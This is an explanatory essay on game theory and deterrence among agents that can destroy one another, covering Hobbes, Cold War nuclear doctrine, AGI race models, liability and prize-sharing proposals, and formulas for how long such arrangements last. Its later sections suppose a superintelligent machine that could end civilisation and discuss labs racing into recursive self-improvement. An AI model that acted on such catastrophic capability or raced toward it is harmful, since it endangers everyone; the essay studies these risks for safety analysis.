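# Keeping many powerful agents from destroying each other: what cooperation theory says

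## The problem and the ideas needed to analyse it

Several agents share a world. Each can destroy all the others, and none can prevent this on its own. Political philosophy, nuclear strategy and game theory all address when such agents can live together. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An "agent" is any party that chooses for itself, such as a state, a firm, a person or an AI system. A "strike" is an act that destroys or permanently disables another agent, or everyone.

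The United States and the Soviet Union lived in roughly this condition for much of the Cold War, and much of the theory comes from people who advised the American government. Writers on AI have since adopted it. According to the textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems*, rational, self-interested agents can together produce outcomes that none of them wants, whether they are AI developers, nations or AI systems. Making each agent reliable therefore does not guarantee that the group is safe.

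### Hobbes on equality and fear

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes began chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) by claiming that people are roughly equal. He granted that some are stronger or quicker than others, but he thought these differences matter little because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger.

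Hobbes derived war from people's roughly equal ability, which gives them roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. When two people want a thing they cannot both have, each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Anyone who plants or builds must expect others to join forces to take the product, perhaps along with his life, and the invaders then face the same danger from the next group. So each person distrusts the rest, which Hobbes called "diffidence", and the most reasonable protection is what he called "anticipation", which means overpowering others by force or trickery until nobody left could be a threat.

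Hobbes argued that even modest agents are drawn into conflict. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and those who only defend themselves could not survive long beside them. He named three causes of quarrel: competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. Diffidence is the most troubling for anyone designing an arrangement for coexistence, since an agent moved by it may want nothing that its victim has and attack only because it expects to be attacked.

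Hobbes doubted that individuals had ever lived this way all over the world, but he thought rulers always had, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another like gladiators. His remedy for individuals was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe.

Hobbes's case for anticipation assumes, without saying so, that someone who kills a rival has nothing more to fear from that rival. If the victim could still hit back, attacking would not make the attacker safe, and the argument would fail. Much of nuclear strategy consists of attempts to ensure that a country can still retaliate after being attacked.

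### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Specifying a game means stating the players, their choices, the outcomes those choices jointly produce, and the payoffs (Axelrod, 2000). A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. If each player chooses only once and sees nothing beforehand, the strategy is the choice itself.

Suppose agents A and B each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or strike. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are invented.

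| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A strikes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that strikes alone survives, but some retaliation reaches it, so it gets 2 instead of 3. Its victim gets 0. If both strike at once, each attack weakens the other, and both agents end up badly damaged and get 1 each.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because an agent that switches to striking falls from 3 to 2. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to holding back falls from 1 to 0. The other two cells are not equilibria, because in each of them either agent would gain by switching alone.

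The outcome therefore depends on what the agents expect of each other as well as on the payoffs in the table. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *q*, then A's expected payoff is 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from striking. Holding back is better only if *q* is above one half. Below that, A strikes out of diffidence alone, although both agents like mutual restraint best. The table fits well with Hobbes's rule of reason, which is to seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it and otherwise to use every advantage of war.

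If the payoff for striking alone rises from 2 to 4, as if the attacker took everything the victim had and suffered no harm, striking is better whatever the other agent does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). Mutual striking is the only equilibrium left, and both agents get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The two tables differ only in the attacker's payoff for striking an agent that holds back.

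### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence prevents an act by changing that number, so that whoever is considering the act expects to lose more than they would gain. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1964), it works only if the enemy concludes that the risks and possible losses of a move exceed its advantages. An attack can therefore seem mad to the defender but sensible to the person who orders it, as Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) point out in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*.

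Let *G* be the attacker's gain if there is no retaliation, *L* its loss if there is, and *p* the probability of retaliation. The threat of retaliation outweighs the temptation to attack only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, so even a very large *L* may not deter an attack if *p* is close to zero.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that others had neglected *p*. Many commentators of the 1950s thought that nuclear weapons on both sides made war nearly impossible. One journalist held that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive. Even at ten separate and heavily sheltered sites, he put the chance of one of them surviving at about one in a million. If ten bombers give ten such chances, *L*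 would have to be around 100,000 times *G* before the threat restrained anybody.

Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Matching the enemy's ability to make a first strike, the opening attack, may contribute little to that. He listed six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force must clear. It must run affordably and without accidents in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its targets in spite of shelters. If a force has an independent 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, its chance of clearing all five is only about one in three.

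He also described a case in which each side can destroy the other's forces and society with a first strike, leaving it unable to strike back. This resembles a gun duel in a Western, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of surviving. The reasoning is the same as in Hobbes's account of anticipation. He also warned against comparing the risk of attacking only with that of a peaceful status quo. A government that fears defeat in a smaller war, or an attack on itself, may see attacking as the smaller risk.

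Mutual assured destruction is the opposite case, in which retaliation would destroy every attacker. In the first table above, the 2s and the 1s all become 0. If the other agent holds back, holding back yields 3 and striking yields 0. If the other agent strikes, both choices yield 0, so expecting an attack is no longer a reason to attack. But an agent that has already lost everything also gains nothing by retaliating, so no one should believe the threat of retaliation without some further support.

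### How the doctrine arose

Wohlstetter wrote shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, while the United States was hurrying to match Soviet rockets. By 1961 the emphasis on survival had become part of official policy. In his budget message that year, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute article, President Kennedy called for enough retaliatory forces to survive a first strike, penetrate the aggressor's defences and inflict unacceptable loss.

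Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, turned this into a planning standard. His *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson on forces for 1968 to 1972 defined "Assured Destruction" as a clear ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society "even after a surprise attack". He also observed that the Soviets seemed to regard American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as Americans regarded theirs. He took the small new Soviet missiles, in hardened and scattered silos, as a sign that the Soviets were worried about such a strike.

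In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A few months later, as Boylan and colleagues recorded, he judged that the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the population would deter the Soviet Union. Such thresholds were estimates of what a foreign leadership could not bear, and nobody had a way to test them.

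Under this standard, defence had an odd implication, because a shield that protects cities from missiles also weakens the other side's second strike. McNamara tried to explain this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit in June 1967, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. That September, McNamara argued publicly that a heavy American missile defence would push the Soviets to add enough weapons to offset it. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" in the speech, which is excerpted in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

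Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, opposed Assured Destruction, and in 1969 he put "Mutual" in front of the name to form the acronym MAD (*In the Shadow of MAD*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001).

It is unclear whether the Soviet leadership ever shared the doctrine. Brennan and his two co-authors found no comparable concept in published Soviet works on strategy. They noted that the Soviets had not significantly improved their bombers when the United States strengthened its air defences in the 1950s, and that Soviet planners gave high priority to civil defence. But the three were arguing for missile defence, and public writings are weak evidence of what a secretive government believes. They also had to explain away a Soviet proposal to ban most missile defences, and two months after their paper the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences.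 Still, the objection shows why the situation and the doctrine need separate treatment. Two agents may each be able to destroy the other after any attack, even if only one of them thinks peace should be kept this way.

### Three kinds of destructive power

"The power to destroy" can mean different things, and the reasons for restraint differ with it.

An agent may be able to destroy one chosen rival and survive if nobody retaliates. Hobbes's killer has this power, and so does a state with accurate missiles. Any harm to the attacker comes from retaliation, so it can hope to avoid harm by disarming the victim first or sheltering its own people. Wohlstetter's worries all concern this kind of power.

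In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device whose only function is to kill all human beings. For perhaps $10 billion, a government buries the device and connects it to a computer, which sets it off if five nuclear bombs explode over the United States. Neither shelters nor a clever first strike would protect an attacker, so the machine looks close to ideal as a deterrent. Kahn rejected it because a failure would kill too many people too automatically, and because even under reliable human control it would give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world. He contrasted it with a "Homicide Pact", in which each of two sides destroys the other, and remarked that practical people would rather die by the enemy's weapons than by their own. A homicide pact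 can break down when one side finds a way to escape retaliation, whereas nobody can escape a doomsday machine, so any error in it endangers everyone.

Agents may also bring about shared ruin, in which all of them lose everything, while pursuing some other aim. The post *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, which summarises work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of a physics experiment that accidentally starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. The experimenters would not be attacking anyone, and no one would survive to punish them. Better knowledge of the danger might restrain them, as could a penalty for running the experiment, whatever its result.

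Accidental war does not belong under this heading. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that decisions cause wars and accidents only trigger those decisions. A false alarm leads to a strike only if someone chooses to act on it, and deterrence can influence that choice, whereas the physics experiment involves no such later choice.

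### What cooperation means

Cooperation here means that agents that could strike each other continue not to. This is a low standard, which agents can meet while they spy on each other, compete and want incompatible things. Hobbes would have called such a condition war, since he thought that war lasts, even when no one is fighting, as long as the parties are known to be ready to fight and there is no assurance that they won't.

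Axelrod's best example in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) comes from the trenches of the First World War. Front-line soldiers often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. According to one account from 1915, it would have been easy to shell the enemy's ration wagons, but the enemy would then have done likewise. In one sector, both sides kept the hour from eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and snipers did not fire at certain places marked by a flag. The soldiers did this against the orders of their high commands. Axelrod concluded that such restraint does not require friendship, trust, altruism, central authority or even an exchange of promises. It did require the same small units to face each other for a long time.

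That last condition limits how much we can infer from the trenches about agents that can destroy each other. A unit that lost its rations could retaliate the next day, and both sides learned from the exchange. But an agent destroyed by a strike can retaliate only if it prepared a second strike beforehand, and neither side can learn from the result.

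## Work out which game is being played

Whether an agent has reason to strike depends on its payoffs in four cases: both sides hold back, it alone strikes, only the other side strikes, or both strike. Three orderings of these payoffs are common in the study of conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, so a hunter who doubts the other's help settles for a rabbit.

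The table below makes a strike the hostile move in each game. Both agents face the same payoffs, so it lists only A's.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A strikes, B holds back | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A holds back, B strikes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both strike | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equilibria without randomising | Both strike | One strikes, the other holds back | Both hold back, or both strike |

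The prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt columns repeat the two games from the previous section. Chicken fits a case where an agent survives, though weakened, if only the other strikes, but neither survives if both strike.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) distinguishes two motives for striking, each measured as a difference between payoffs. "Greed" is what an agent gains by striking a rival that holds back. "Fear" is the loss it avoids by striking when the rival strikes too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both equal 1. In chicken, greed is 1 and fear is −1, while in the stag hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1.

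Which game the agents are playing matters to anyone designing an arrangement, because assurance prevents only attacks motivated by fear. In a stag hunt, an agent that is certain its rival will hold back will hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, the same certainty gives it a reason to attack, so preventing the attack requires changing the payoffs.

Writers disagree about which game describes a given rivalry. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister can gain a decisive advantage in the air by speeding up work on autonomous weapons while the rival limits its own. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to build superintelligent AI is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag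 hunt, because states put survival first and the race itself endangers it.

### Where the ruin falls

The threat of ruin lowers some of the four numbers, and its effect depends on which ones.

In the first case, ruin follows only if both agents strike, so the last payoff drops to −10. The stag hunt then loses its bad equilibrium, because holding back is better whatever the other agent does. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. An agent no longer wants to strike if the other does, but striking a restrained rival still yields 4 rather than 3, so mutual restraint is no more stable than before.

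In chicken, the worse a crash would be, the less often it happens. In Clifton's version, each driver scores 0 if both give way and −10 if they crash. If only one gives way, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. Let a crash score −*X*, and let *s* be the probability that the other driver drives on. Giving way then scores −*s* on average, and driving on scores (1 − *s*) − *Xs*. The two are equal when *s* = 1/*X*. If neither driver knows who will give way, each drives on one time in ten when *X* is 10, and they crash one time in a hundred. When *X* is 100, they crash one time in ten thousand. However bad the crash, its probability never reaches zero, and a driver who is confident the other will give way still drives on.

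If any single strike ruins everyone, all three games become the game already described under mutual assured destruction. Greed is strongly negative and fear is zero, so the agents don't need to trust each other to hold back.

Retaliation is rarely so certain. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives payoffs for a nuclear conflict in which striking first weakens the reply without preventing it: 0 if both refrain, −2 for a lone attacker, −4 if both strike and −5 for a victim that refrained. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. An agent should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above one third. If the lone attacker's payoff were −4 instead of −2, the threshold would fall to one fifth, so more destructive retaliation does help here by reducing the trust that restraint requires.

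### A catastrophe that the bystander shares

Retaliation falls on the attacker, but an accident with a dangerous technology also harms agents that took no part in it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance scholar David Tan argues that because this harm is shared, the risk of an accident does not restrain agents. His example is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that humans can.

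Two agents compete, and whoever deploys AGI first is the leader. The system is worth *V* and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each of them loses *D*. The leader also pays a cost *I*. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: *L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

An agent wants to deploy first when *L* is greater than *F*. Both payoffs include the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels, leaving (1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*. Agents therefore deploy once *V* reaches *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), no matter how large *D* is.

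Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which an agent that waits survives and gets 0. There, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the victim, and the trigger is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which rises with *D*. With *I* = 10, π = 0.5 and *S* = 0, the two triggers are:

| Loss from ruin, *D* | Trigger in the AGI race | Trigger in the nuclear standoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

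The leader's payoff is positive only when *V* exceeds what Tan calls the survival threshold, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). With *S* = 0, this equals the nuclear trigger. The "suicide region" lies between the race trigger and the survival threshold, where agents deploy even though they expect a loss. If *V* = 60 and *D* = 100, the leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, which is still better than the follower's −50.

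A larger *D* widens this region. The survival threshold minus the race trigger is 100 when *D* is 100, and 1,000 when *D* is 1,000. (Tan's proposition subtracts in the opposite order, which gives the gap the wrong sign.) Agents start deploying when *V* reaches 20 in both cases, but the larger catastrophe makes more of those deployments bad bets. A planner who counted both agents' losses would wait until *V* reached 220 in the first case and 2,020 in the second.

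*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of competing firms. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

Tan's trigger can even fall as the danger grows. If each agent thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, each has an extra reason to deploy first. This "saviour premium" equals *D* times the difference between the two probabilities. If an agent puts the chance of safety at 0.5 for its own system and 0.45 for its rival's, the premium is 5 when *D* is 100, and the trigger drops from 20 to 10. When *D* is 1,000, the premium is 50, and the agent would deploy a system worth nothing to keep the rival from going first. Both agents can believe their own system is safer, though at most one can be right. Tan links the effect to the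 unilateralist's curse, the tendency of whoever judges a risky act most favourably to take it on everyone's behalf.

He also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightened everyone, would not slow the race, because it would raise only the agents' estimates of *D*. That conclusion seems hasty. A disaster could also make agents less confident that their systems are safe, which would lower π, and the trigger does depend on π. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25 for both agents, the trigger would double to 40.

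### If I don't, will someone else?

The result depends entirely on an assumption in the follower's payoff that if this agent waits, the other one deploys. The nuclear formula instead assumes that if this agent waits, nothing happens. The two triggers therefore differ because the formulas make different assumptions about the rival, and the difference between AGI and nuclear weapons matters only to the extent that it justifies those assumptions.

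Let *p* be the probability that some other agent deploys if this one holds back, and keep *S* = 0. Holding back then yields −*p*(1 − π)*D*, and the trigger becomes:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)*D*)/π

This is Tan's trigger at *p* = 1 and the nuclear trigger at *p* = 0. In between, a larger catastrophe does restrain agents, though only weakly if *p* is close to 1. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and each other agent independently has a 5 per cent chance of deploying.

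| Number of agents | Chance that another deploys | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 970 |
| 10 | 37% | about 650 |
| 50 | 92% | about 101 |

Each of the fifty agents has less reason to wait than either of the two, even though it is no more reckless, because its own restraint is less likely to prevent anything. The table probably understates the problem because it fixes every rival's chance of deploying at 5 per cent. In reality the rivals would be making the same calculation, and a lower trigger would make each of them more likely to deploy.

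Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the high value of *p*. They take no position on what an agent should do if its opponent is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to. Racing persuades others that they must race too, so an agent that holds back makes its opponents less likely to race. It can still influence them through agreements or, less safely, threats of sabotage. If this is right, an opponent's behaviour during a race is a poor guide to *p*, which depends on what the opponent would do if this agent stopped.

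Part of their case was that no race to AGI was yet under way in mid-2025. That is harder to maintain now. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, November 2026) describes AI companies as starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. But an opponent that has started racing may still be open to influence.

The formula with *p* also assumes that one deployment settles everything, so an agent that goes first replaces its rival's risk with its own. Conitzer tests a related assumption in a game where each of two players can press a button that starts recursive self-improvement. A player who presses the button gains 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players.

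If the damage from two presses adds up, pressing changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. When *r* is below 1/2, both players are better off if both press than if neither does. Between 1/2 and 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 1 neither player presses. In this version, a large enough catastrophe deters the players, as common sense suggests.

Now suppose that such processes either always end in ruin or never do, and nobody knows which. A second press then adds no risk. With *r* = 3/2, neither player would press alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But a player whose rival has pressed gets 1 − *r* by pressing and −*r* by refraining, so mutual pressing is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of *r*. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a duplex that may be built of extremely flammable material. Neither would light a candle alone, but once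 one has, a second candle doesn't change whether the house burns, so the other neighbour may as well enjoy one too. He thinks both could end up lighting candles out of habit, if they had always lit small ones and then only large ones were on sale.

Conitzer suspects that the right model lies between his two extremes. Suppose a second press adds a fraction *k* of the first one's damage. A player whose rival has pressed then gains 1 − *kr* by pressing too, which is negative once *r* exceeds 1/*k*. If *k* is 0.1, mutual pressing stops being an equilibrium when *r* exceeds 10. The cancellation is therefore exact only if a second reckless agent adds no danger, and even a small addition matters if the catastrophe is large enough.

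### A model in which risk restrains

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a conclusion that looks like the opposite of Tan's. In their model, two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country will build AGI. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of building it. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace builds it with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

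A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of being first, and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than *c*, but mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if the gain is smaller.

Take *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, numbers invented for illustration, so that the gain from accelerating is 16.

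| Country 1's payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only Country 1 accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Only Country 2 accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At *c* = 10, accelerating is better in every case. At *c* = 30, the payoffs form a stag hunt, in which mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium. It would remain one even at *c* = 1,000, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs *c* whatever it does. Tan's cancellation therefore occurs in the RAND model when the rival has already chosen to race.

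The two models differ mainly in their starting point. Tan explains that Abraham and her colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Restraint also means something different in each. In the RAND model, two restrained countries still get AGI, but without the catastrophic loss.

The models agree when the rival's restraint is uncertain. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the Abraham and colleagues model, restraint is better when *qc* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In Tan's model with *S* = 0, it is better when *q*(1 − π)*D* is greater than π*V* − *I*. Both conditions weigh the private gain from going ahead against the harm of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that holding back would avert it. In the example, restraint is better for a country if it is more than about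 53 per cent confident that its rival will hold back when *c* is 30, but that threshold falls below 2 per cent when *c* is 1,000. Agents that are sure of each other's recklessness may still race when the danger is greater, but an agent needs to be more certain of its rival's recklessness to justify racing.

The LessWrong post gives the chance of doom above which the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt for an agent that could build superintelligence alone. That threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because the calculation assumes the rival has paused. So fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can keep two agents racing.

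Models in which firms choose their pace continuously support the view that danger can restrain them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a common disaster that becomes more likely as the leading firm's capabilities move further beyond what is safe. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind studied. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are possible, and at high risk only pacing is. This contradicts any general claim that the size of a shared catastrophe is irrelevant. The results probably differ from Tan's partly because each further step by the leader adds danger, whereas Tan's agents face a single deployment that one of them will certainly make.

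In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), the outcome depends on trust, meaning a firm's belief that its rival is rational and would stop if it saw the other stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both equilibria. Transparency does not always help, according to passages from the paper quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*. A firm that learns of its rival's decision sooner loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

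### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. One is a liability that falls on the leader alone, so that it cannot cancel out. With a liability of *K* for an unsafe deployment, the trigger rises to (*I* + (1 − π)*K*)/((1 − 2*S*)π). When *S* = 0, *K* must equal 2*D* for the trigger to reach the planner's level, one *D* for each agent that ruin would harm. In the running example with *D* = 1,000, a liability of 2,000 raises the trigger from 20 to 2,020.

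After an extinction, though, nobody is left to pay or collect damages, so a penalty due only then adds nothing to the loss the leader already faces. Tan therefore wants the leader to hand over collateral in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The leader would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows, so somebody could still collect the penalty. Tan does not mention that this also lowers the amount required. His formula charges the liability only if the system proves unsafe, so the liability has to be larger than a certain forfeit, which need be only 2(1 − π)*D*, or 1,000 in the example.

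Tan concedes that no company or state could post enough collateral to cover global ruin. He expects liability to work best for disasters that are severe but survivable, though he notes that a smaller sum still raises the trigger somewhat. An agent that expects to dominate the world may be willing to lose its collateral. His players are also sovereign agents, so a regulator has authority over them only if they grant it.

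An experiment with human participants is also evidence against relying on private penalties. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) kept choosing unsafe development even when it put them at substantial personal risk. Their choices depended on whether they were ahead or behind and on what their opponents had done.

Tan's other change is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to hand over part of its gains. As the follower's share *S* approaches one half, the trigger rises without limit, because leading loses its advantage over following. To match the planner, *S* must reach (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*). That is about 45 per cent when *D* is 100 and 49.5 per cent when *D* is 1,000, so a large catastrophe requires a nearly equal split.

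*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) roughly compares two approaches: making labs answer for the danger they create, and dividing the prize. In its model of *N* competing labs, each lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard that its research creates. The probability of catastrophe is 33 per cent if each lab counts all the hazard it adds but still competes for the prize, and 12 per cent if the labs stop competing for the prize but still ignore most of the hazard. These figures depend on how the model is calibrated, but they suggest that dividing the prize could reduce the risk more. However, the winner would have to share the prize after gaining the power to refuse.

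## Calculate how long the arrangement can last

Even when payoffs favour restraint, an agent may misread a warning, lose control of its weapons or come under a leader who wants destruction. If one such failure destroys everyone, the arrangement lasts only until the first failure, and small chances of failure add up over many agents and years.

Suppose that each of *N* agents has a chance *P* of causing ruin in any given year, independently of the others. One agent gets through a year safely with probability 1 − *P*, so all of them get through *t* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Nt*). Setting this equal to one half and solving for *t* gives the median lifetime:

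*t* = ln(0.5) / (*N* ln(1 − *P*))

When *P* is small, this is roughly 0.7/(*NP*). John Sotos, a physician and Air Force officer, derived the formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018) to estimate how long civilisations survive once many individuals can end them. The first two rows below use an illustrative *P* of 0.1 per cent, and the last two are his examples, with molecular biologists as the agents.

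| Agents | Chance per agent per year | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 346 years |
| 9 | 0.1% | 77 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | 231 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in a million | 23 years |

The time to ruin can fall far from the median. If each of nine agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing ruin each year, the chance of ruin reaches 5 per cent in under six years, but there is also a 5 per cent chance that the arrangement lasts more than 330 years. A designer can also start with a target and calculate the risk allowed per agent. For nine agents to have a 95 per cent chance of getting through a century, each must keep its yearly chance of causing ruin below about one in 17,500.

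A growing number of agents shortens these lifetimes. If *N* rises by 2 per cent a year, the 77 years become 47.

Sotos built on a 2013 model by Cooper in which anyone in the population can do the damage. As Sotos describes it, ten billion people, increasing by 2 per cent a year, each have a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing a biological agent that kills about half of humanity. Extinction, defined as fewer than 4,000 people, comes after 8,000 years on average, even though these figures imply about a thousand releases in the first year. Humanity probably lasts that long because each attack also kills potential attackers. At around 300,000 people, releases would come roughly every 35 years, about as long as a population growing at 2 per cent takes to double. The population would therefore probably be small for most of the 8,000 years.

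### Constant and falling hazard

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the arrangement ends in ruin, given that it has lasted so far. For the nine agents it is about 0.9 per cent. Any constant rate above zero makes ruin certain eventually, because the chance of survival shrinks by the same fraction every year and approaches zero.

A falling failure rate gives the arrangement some chance of lasting for ever, provided the yearly rates add up to a finite total. If the rate starts at 0.9 per cent and falls smoothly, halving every ten years, the total over all future time is 0.009 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.13. The chance of lasting for ever is then *e*^(−0.13), about 88 per cent.

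Ruin is certain unless the rate falls fast enough for its total over all time to be finite. Suppose instead that the rate is half its starting value after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty, and so on. These rates add up without limit, so ruin is still certain, but the median lifetime is about 22,000 years. Over the first century, the chance of survival is 41 per cent with the constant rate, 81 per cent with the slowly falling rate and 88 per cent with the rate that halves every decade. For most practical purposes, then, lowering the rate early matters more than whether the total is finite.

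If the risk of nuclear war starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year, it never adds up to more than 2 per cent. People who favour abolishing nuclear weapons sometimes argue that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero, and The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* repeats this argument. It is true but proves little, because the total risk can still stay low. The article's own objection is that the years are not independent. War was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. This is a good reason to doubt a constant hazard rate, but it does not show that the rate falls. A crisis can also leave each side more afraid of the other, and the caution that follows may fade.

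### Adding one more agent

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, applied the same formula to a machine that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. He argued that such a machine can do harm only through means such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology, and that people already control means capable of ending civilisation. Its arrival therefore raises *N* by one. This shortens the median lifetime by 28 days if 3,000 biologists can already end civilisation, and by less than seven hours if 30,000 can.

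These figures assume that the machine is no more likely to cause ruin than a biologist is. Sotos also considered an agent with a hundred times the usual *P*, which he counted as a hundred ordinary agents and thought hardly newsworthy. Adding it would shorten the median of 231 years by about seven years. He then considered a machine with a 5 per cent yearly chance of ending civilisation, equivalent to about 50,000 biologists. Adding that machine to his first example, a calculation he did not do, reduces the median to about 13 years.

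Sotos replied that a world with 50,000 people able to end civilisation is nearer and more probable than murderous software. He counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median lifetime would be 3.8 years, and adding the dangerous machine would reduce it only to 3.0. But publishing on genetic techniques is poor evidence that someone could make and spread such a plague, and in his earlier paper Sotos counted only agents that could do both.

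But another of Sotos's examples shows that one large risk can outweigh thousands of small ones, because the hazard rate is their sum. He counted 2,755 people and families with at least a billion dollars, perhaps enough to pay for such a weapon. If each has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of using one, the median is 251 years, but if one of them has a 15 per cent chance, it drops to 4.2. His conclusion about superintelligence therefore holds only if the danger from people is already large compared with the danger from the machine.

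The formula also holds every other agent's *P* constant, whoever joins. In a stag hunt, however, each agent's willingness to strike depends on what it expects the rest to do, so a frightening newcomer could make the others more likely to strike. If its arrival raised each of the 3,000 biologists' *P* from one to two in a million, the median would halve to about 116 years even if the newcomer did nothing.

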